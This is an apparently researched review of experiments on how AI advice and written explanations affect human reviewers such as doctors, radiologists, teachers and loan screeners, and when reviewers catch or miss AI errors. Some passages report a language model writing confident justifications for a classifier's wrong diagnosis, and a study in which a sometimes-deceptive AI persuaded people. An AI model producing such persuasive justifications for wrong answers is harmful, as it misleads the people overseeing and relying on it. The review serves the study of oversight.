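| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
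| Written explanation | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Written explanations gave the best overall result only because five-sixths of the advice was right. How much more they hurt when the advice was wrong is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers estimated the difference at 4.8 points after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, but anything from 0.3 to 9.3 would fit the data, and each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

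The researchers used an image classifier to make each diagnosis and a separate language model to write the explanation. The text therefore could not be a faithful account of the classifier's reasons, and when the classifier was wrong, the language model wrote a justification for the wrong answer. In one case, the classifier misidentified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's uneven shape, colour and border to the textbook signs of melanoma. The language model rarely invented features. More often, it based a confident explanation on features that were only partly present or hard to see, which a reader without training cannot judge.

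Lay readers were also poor at judging the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations persuaded people more than heat maps or similar images did, and the difference was most noticeable for explanations the dermatologists rated poorly. When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were worse at judging when to be confident.

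Marusich and colleagues tried to vary how persuasive the AI's explanations were. All four groups were about equally accurate, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. But people followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, both when it was right and when it was wrong. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

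The unchanged accuracy is not very surprising. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. If reasons made people follow both its right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, they would gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right ones and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. A net gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 80 people in each group.

In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners' behaviour changed most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Without AI, they rejected 38% of the entries that GPT-4 would have rejected. They rejected about 60% when they saw only the recommendation, and about 65% when they also saw reasons for it. Adding reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry. Screeners followed that recommendation 88% of the time in both formats.

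The published accounts of this experiment differ on whether explained advice helped screeners. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that screeners did better with AI advice, explained or not, than without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In that version, the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. In both accounts, adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice but didn't improve their decisions beyond what the bare recommendation achieved. The panel's opinion is a debatable standard for a right decision, since nobody yet knows which of these ventures will succeed.

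People can also understand a model better without making different decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn SHAP scores into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

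Wrong advice did not seem to mislead the physicians in Xu and colleagues' second experiment. It changed their accuracy by about 2 points at most in any format, and even that could be chance. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's argument against their training, while lay people use the same text to form their initial opinion.

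It is plausible that the physicians resisted the wrong advice, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without help, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI wrongly calls it psoriasis, the physician switches to psoriasis, and the true answer is Lyme disease. The physician has deferred to the AI completely, but the accuracy score is unchanged because both answers were wrong. To show resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Accuracy did fall in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where clinicians started from 73% and wrong advice could lower it much further.

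A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, defined as those who gave correct answers only where the AI was right, was also about 7 percentage points higher among students. This measure has a similar weakness, because a student who knows too little to diagnose the harder cases would count as deferential even after ignoring the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice, since the definition tends to pick out people who know less.

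Written explanations did help the physicians in one way. Those who had them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could be useful in a clinic, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. Lay people did not get this benefit.

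Lane and colleagues found that reasons swayed experts and other screeners by similar amounts. The 72 experts were MIT Solve's own staff, judges and affiliates, and the other 156 screeners were mostly business students. However, knowing an organisation's competition well may be a different sort of expertise from knowing medicine, and nobody can look up whether an early-stage idea is good.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma first with AI advice alone and then with added explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to cancers and harmless marks, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This is one of the better results for explanations, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average also cannot show whether they caught more of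 the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct advice.

Spitzer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on experts because they counted how often radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses. The radiologists, who had 13.6 years of experience on average, rejected roughly 70% of the wrong diagnoses when the system gave an answer with almost no explanation. They rejected far fewer when it gave a ranked list. Expertise probably helps people resist wrong advice, but the way a system presents its advice can undo much of that protection.

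### Does step-by-step reasoning expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with almost no explanation. The researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion than anyone else, that the reasoning helped doctors "identify and correct potential errors" in the advice, but their figures on how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis do not support it.

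| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Near-bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw the near-bare answer, so the reasoning does not seem to have exposed errors. The second row also shows that faulty reasons for a right diagnosis made radiologists less willing to accept it in the other two formats, but with step-by-step reasoning they accepted it 94.0% of the time. Doctors who were examining each step would surely have hesitated more often. Accepting a right diagnosis does not harm the patient, but accepting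 it despite faulty reasons suggests that faults in a long chain of reasoning can pass unnoticed. The researchers observe that whether the explanation was correct made little difference to whether doctors followed the advice.

A simpler explanation for much of the 12.2 points is that the group shown step-by-step reasoning got better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as their presentation. Its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the near-bare answer and 13 with the first item on the ranked list. Each case is worth 5 points of accuracy and radiologists followed about nine in ten right diagnoses, so one extra right diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gap between step-by-step reasoning and the near-bare answer.

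The researchers checked for this problem in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the near-bare answer, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The researchers rightly object that the second check excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. But the scores were so high that GPT-4 was probably right in most of the remaining cases, so these provide little evidence about catching errors. That leaves the four cases where the step-by-step version was wrong to show whether reasoning helps doctors catch errors, and in those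 the doctors did no better than with a near-bare answer.

The results for the ranked list are more worrying. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as they adopted a wrong diagnosis in the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a tumour in that eye that had spread. The step-by-step version correctly named melanoma of the eye, but the list put a general label, metastatic carcinoma, first and left out melanoma.

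This result also calls for caution, because the list was wrong in more cases than the other formats were, and some of its errors may have been close enough to the right answer to mislead anyone. It is still a warning to designers, because listing alternatives is good practice in medicine, and a clinic might well choose a ranked list because it seems the format most open to alternatives.

### Can the reader check the claim?

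Lane and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence on checking. MIT Solve screens entries on five criteria. Three are largely factual, such as whether the entrant has built a prototype. The other two depend on judgement, such as whether an entry is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Screeners who saw GPT-4's reasons for rejecting an entry agreed with the rejection 12 points more often when the criterion depended on judgement, but no more or less often when it was factual.

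A screener can check the application to see whether a prototype exists but can't look up whether an idea is promising, so a confident paragraph may have more influence on the second judgment. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override factual rejections, especially when the AI gave reasons. This fits the idea that screeners rely less on the AI when they can check its claims, though people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more. Every screener had a timer set to two and a half minutes per entry, which left little time to look things up.

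The other experiments roughly fit this pattern. Lay people could see the mole but did not know what an irregular border should look like. Marusich and colleagues' participants could check every fact in the explanation against the table, but those facts were not enough to determine whether the student had passed. An easily verified claim is no help if the doubtful part is the step from the claim to the conclusion. In Lind's case, the officer can check the income figure against her payslips, but nothing in her file would show whether borrowers with debts like hers usually miss a payment in the first year.

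Readers do better when an explanation contains something they can immediately recognise as wrong. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played a lender who received an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override it. They could judge that reason unacceptable without knowing whether the borrower would repay. The recommendation they overrode would have made the most money, so the explanation exposed a bad reason rather than a wrong prediction. Explanations also helped only if people looked at them, and participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

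Reviewers may notice plainly illogical arguments in the same way. Danry and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether statements were true with help from an AI that was sometimes deceptive. Marusich and colleagues cite the study as showing that deceptive explanations could persuade people more than honest ones. The deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, but a language model can usually produce a valid argument from a false premise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. People noticed fewer errors when the model wrote in a confident tone, and they tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with the conclusion.

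That habit can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer and other colleagues attached wrong explanations to correct advice. People picked up the faulty reasoning and later did worse on the task when they worked without the AI. A trainee loan officer might similarly learn the wrong rule if an AI rightly recommends refusing loans but gives a false reason every day, such as that 35% is over a 40% limit.

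### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made a diagnosis before seeing it. The other half saw it from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the advice hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information.

Whether people saw the advice before or after answering made no detectable difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Showing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who were right only where the AI was right rose by 8.4 points on average, though this could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest rise, 19.0 points, came with written explanations. The researchers conclude that seeing the advice first makes errors worse, and recommend having people commit to an answer before they see it. The evidence for this is suggestive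 but not conclusive, because their measure of deference partly reflects how much people know.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software that supports the opposite order. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived before the doctor had formed a view, but did little afterwards. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, so it can help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

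### How often the model is right

Differences in model accuracy explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. An explanation that makes people follow a model's advice more often looks helpful when the model is accurate, useless when it is mediocre and harmful when it is bad, even though the explanation affects readers the same way each time.

Xu and colleagues' results for lay participants give a rough estimate of the overall effect on accuracy. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the images, written explanations change accuracy by 13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*) points, and the prediction alone changes it by 8.6 × *p* − 14.6 × (1 − *p*).

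| Share of AI predictions that are right | Bare prediction | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 83%, as in the experiment | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 60% | -0.7 | -0.4 |
| 50% | -3.0 | -3.9 |

On these figures, written explanations beat the bare prediction until the AI's accuracy drops to about 58%, by which point people would do better with no advice. This assumes people would react the same way to a worse model, but they might learn to distrust it, especially if they found out about its mistakes.

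These experiments used versions of GPT-4 and image classifiers of a similar age, and current systems are far more accurate. As models improve, written explanations should therefore improve overall accuracy more, even if readers become no better at noticing the remaining errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 on its own was already more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it was helping, so radiologists who copied its every answer would have scored higher without catching any of its errors.

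Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. Most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which saves people a worrying trip to the doctor. A persuasive explanation of why a melanoma is harmless could lead to someone's death, yet in an accuracy score, correctly dismissing one harmless mole offsets that mistake.

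## Why do experts let wrong advice through?

Persuasive writing cannot be the whole reason experts accept bad advice. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study adopted roughly three in ten wrong diagnoses even when GPT-4 gave almost no reasons for them. Automation bias, which people often cite as the cause, is only a name for this tendency. The officer who signs Marta Lind's refusal may believe the software knows better, may misjudge how much its advice adds to the file, or may have only a minute for each case. Some of these causes are much better supported by evidence than others.

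### Deference to the label

One way to test deference is to show people the same mistake and change only who supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. Some saw work with four correct answers, worth 8, so the suggested mark was three points too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, worth 2, so it was three points too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

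| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. The researchers estimate that this distance was 22% greater after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference. That estimate is imprecise, but the label also mattered more for harsh marks in a test that pooled both cases.

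Teachers were still further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient than when it was harsh, whichever label they saw. The label also seems to be the smaller part of the problem, because teachers were 1.4 points out even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's. The suggested mark probably pulled their own marks towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

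On average, the teachers reported being neutral about whether AI could grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from -5 to +5) and somewhat unwilling to let it grade (-1.03). Among those who wrote reservations, about three in four raised ethical concerns, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about whether they will defer to it.

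Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that an AI label protects harsh marks in particular because people read strictness as competence. In their statistical analysis, the researchers also attribute much of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying the mark they had just given.

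A label can also change how responsible people feel. In an experiment led by Emma Wiles, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, each manager was told that the work came from one of three sources: an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that the managers, more than 1,200 in all, found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, while the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8.

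### Counting the same evidence twice

Some experts give AI too little weight and are still misled by it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

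The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. In the researchers' fitted model, an ideal reader gives a weight of 1 both to their own reading and to whatever the AI adds. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

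The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one in five patients has a lung condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the condition as in people without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also four times as common in people with the condition.

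If the AI detected a separate sign that the radiologist missed, the odds rise to 16 to 4, or 80%. If it reacted to the same shadow the radiologist saw, the probability is still 50%, and a radiologist who multiplies the odds by four has counted the shadow twice.

The low weight on the AI shrinks this error without removing it. In the model, the weight is an exponent, so a factor of 4 becomes 4 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.4. Odds of 1.4 to 1 are a probability of 59%. (The 0.88 makes no difference here, because the radiologist's own reading gives even odds.)

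| What the AI reacted to | Correct probability | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sign | 80% | 59% |
| The same shadow | 50% | 59% |

The same habit therefore makes the radiologist use the AI too little in one case and too much in the other. Most real X-rays will fall between these two cases.

Double counting would also explain when the AI did harm. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although the researchers calculate that combining the AI's estimates with their own correctly would have lowered them. For example, if an X-ray shows a shadow and the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays with similar shadows, an estimate of 40% is mildly reassuring. But it looks like a warning if the radiologist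 compares it only with the overall rate of illness, say one patient in five.

These are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The AI gave only numbers. An explanation that pointed to the shadow might have helped a radiologist see that the AI was repeating evidence they already had, but the experiment did not test that.

Fact-checkers, like radiologists, can under-use AI advice. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a group that studies the digital economy, describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, by contrast, followed about nine in ten correct diagnoses. One reason may be that a reviewer can simply adopt a named diagnosis, but has to work out how to combine a probability with their own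 view.

### Outcomes that contradict the advice

Reviewers might learn to distrust a bad system if they see how its cases turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with doctors recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

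The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
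|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels skewed the evidence the doctors collected. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 recover. The same doctor treated about 11 of the other 30 and would have seen about 8 recover. Anyone who counted only the recoveries would think the drug worked twice as well in the first group. To find out that the drug did nothing, the doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

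The correlations fit this account. In both experiments, doctors who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients tended to rate the drug as more effective for them. As with the teachers, attitudes did not predict behaviour well. In the first experiment, neither a doctor's general view of AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors could have been sensible to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for rating a useless drug at 67.6 after watching 60 cases.

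The experiments don't show that the AI caused the errors, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. An earlier study by the same team, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, found the same errors in lay people without presenting the labels as an AI's work, so any category that looks authoritative might have this effect.

These doctors at least got feedback on every decision. Lind's loan officer will never learn whether Lind would have repaid, so even a very attentive officer could not tell from outcomes that the bank refuses too many applicants like Lind.

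### Choosing not to look

Some reviewers have a reason to avoid finding fault with the advice. In Chan's experiment, participants decided whether a private lender should fund one or both of two unemployed applicants who had each asked for a real $10,000 loan. The AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Some participants could earn a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 that depended on repayment. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), the 2,512 participants were recruited online, so the experiment is evidence about ordinary people acting as loan officers.

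*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's lending experiment chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Chan found that participants with a stake in repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when an arbitrary detail replaced the borrowers' race and gender. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), used whether a phone number was odd or even. It seems that these participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination and would have been less reluctant to read an explanation about something else.

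Participants risked a smaller bonus by looking at the explanations. Explanations that exposed such bias made them 7.4 points more likely to allocate loans equally, which meant funding someone the AI expected to default. But the bonuses were tiny, so the experiment can't show how strongly a real salary would affect a loan officer, who also has professional duties and a reputation to protect.

People can also pass up an explanation because they don't see its value. In a second experiment without the fairness issue, the AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because a score based on the gap would now look too pessimistic. But the average amount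 they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experiment guided them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

A loan officer could make the same mistake with Lind. The payslip from her second job is most useful if the officer also knows which income figure the software used, but having the payslip may make the officer feel less need to ask.

### How often reviewers override

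There is little field evidence on overrides, and one figure is often repeated. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that this audit relied on limited data, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes the same figure to a 2014 study. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may well be right, but these reports could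 all come from one measurement.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show over-reliance, since most of the scores may have been right. Some scores do look too low in hindsight. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. But if most women get low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even if the program ranks risk fairly well. The figures also don't show how often an officer had evidence at the time that should have raised the score.

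### How long they spend

Organisations can measure review times fairly easily. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained documents showing that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 20,000 hours if each case had taken four minutes. The doctors could deny these requests in bulk without examining patient records, so the average reflects batch sign-offs more than fast reading.

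Cigna (2023) replied that the software is not AI, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. The software matches the billing codes from the treating doctor against the insurer's coverage rules. But simple software can still be wrong about a case, and a reviewing doctor cannot find out in 1.2 seconds that the patient's record justifies a treatment when the billing code does not.

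Cigna's doctors also had little time for other cases. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, an advance decision on whether to cover a treatment. In a ProPublica story reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, former medical director Debbie Day recalled colleagues saying they could not do the job well in that time. She also alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, who had no time limit, averaged 2.79 minutes per patient. Four minutes might therefore be enough for a simple case, but probably not for one with a long medical record.

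None of these figures shows how many errors the doctors would have caught with more time. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) comes closer. It uses a small-business lender's records to measure how much profit loan officers added beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned. They added less when they were mentally fatigued or averse to algorithms, and more when they gathered "soft" information, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. Profit doesn't account for the harm to people wrongly refused loans.

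### Rare errors and the power to object

People often assume that reviewers stop looking for errors when errors are rare. Reviewers would have a reason to stop, because most of their checks would seem pointless. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases and checking a file takes ten minutes, a reviewer has to work for almost 17 hours, on average, to find one error.

The experiments with teachers and doctors don't test this assumption. Every suggested mark the teachers saw was wrong, and the doctors' labels were all meaningless. Reviewers who had watched a system get hundreds of cases right might defer more than these participants did, but that is a guess.

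The effect of authority is also mostly assumed. The teachers could enter any mark they liked, whereas a loan officer may need a manager's approval to overturn a refusal and may be blamed if the borrower defaults. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that found employees having to justify AI-generated decisions they had not made and often did not fully understand. It is hard to object from that position, but this finding doesn't measure how many errors get through.

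There is better evidence that reviewers need information the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' estimates were 4% closer to the specialists' verdict when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Lind's payslips could help her loan officer in the same way. An officer who sees only the score and the paragraph cannot know about her second job, however sceptical they are of the software.

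## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Showing Marta Lind's payslips on the same screen as the advice is an obvious way to help her loan officer. Researchers have tested this idea and several others. A fair trial measures how many errors reviewers catch, how much good advice they reject, and how long they take.

### Showing the evidence

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check an AI's answers about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had asked the AI for plausible mistakes, so about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched most closely to the answer. The third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

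| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

The percentages are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People with the passages took eight seconds longer than people with the explanation and caught about twice as many errors. This difference barely showed in overall accuracy, which was between 81 and 86% in all three groups.

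People who saw the passages also rejected more correct answers. Three paragraphs may not have been enough to confirm an answer that drew on the whole article. For such answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than people with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

The trial's design also put the model-written explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but they had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

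Reviewers have to read evidence for it to help them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims using AI verdicts, half of which were correct. Each claim had two source documents one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened all of them. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, people followed the links only 10 to 28% of the time. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one.

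Participants accepted 32 to 39% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the type of explanation, and those differences could be due to chance. They also declined to use 27% of the right ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people would have missed without them. Participants could either accept a verdict or "do more research", which is an easier choice than overruling the AI.

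### Splitting the advice into parts

A recommendation often combines several kinds of information, and a reviewer who sees that they conflict might become suspicious. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI gave one verdict based on the photographs, one based on the specifications and an overall verdict based on all the information. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and others saw all three.

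Seeing the parts made people catch fewer errors. They rejected 35.8% of the wrong verdicts, while people who saw only the overall verdict rejected 41.9%. They also accepted more of the correct verdicts (74.7% versus 69.8%).

The harm came from cars for which the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Reviewers who saw the two verdicts separately rejected wrong advice on these cars less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference (46.2% and 46.7%).

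People apparently took agreement between the AI's parts as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its parts agreed or not. The same model had also produced both parts, so they could share a mistake. Disagreement might be a useful warning in a system where it predicts errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, but have not tested this.

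Half of the participants also got written explanations. These raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice. The rejection rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both the parts and the explanations decided correctly most often, 66.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

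### Arguments on both sides

Another remedy is to show reviewers the case against an answer alongside the written reasons for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of which an AI had answered correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

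| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The figures from Palod and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only paired arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with paired arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people with a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a simple measure of how well people told them apart, was 21 points for both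 paired arguments and the full reasoning. People who read the full reasoning accepted more answers of both kinds than people with paired arguments.

The samples are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

The paired arguments could run to 500 words, twice the limit for the one-sided argument, and the case against was not always informative. In one example, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against listed possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the AI had made any of them. A reader who knows calculus could dismiss these objections at once, but most participants could not.

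The researchers chose these problems so that participants couldn't check the answers themselves. That isolates the effect of the explanation, but it makes the result a poor guide to how reviewers who can check would perform. When participants said they already knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with its answer alone and only 61.5% of the time with paired arguments. Those figures probably rest on few cases. Still, an officer who can open Lind's file may gain more from reading it than from reading two arguments about it.

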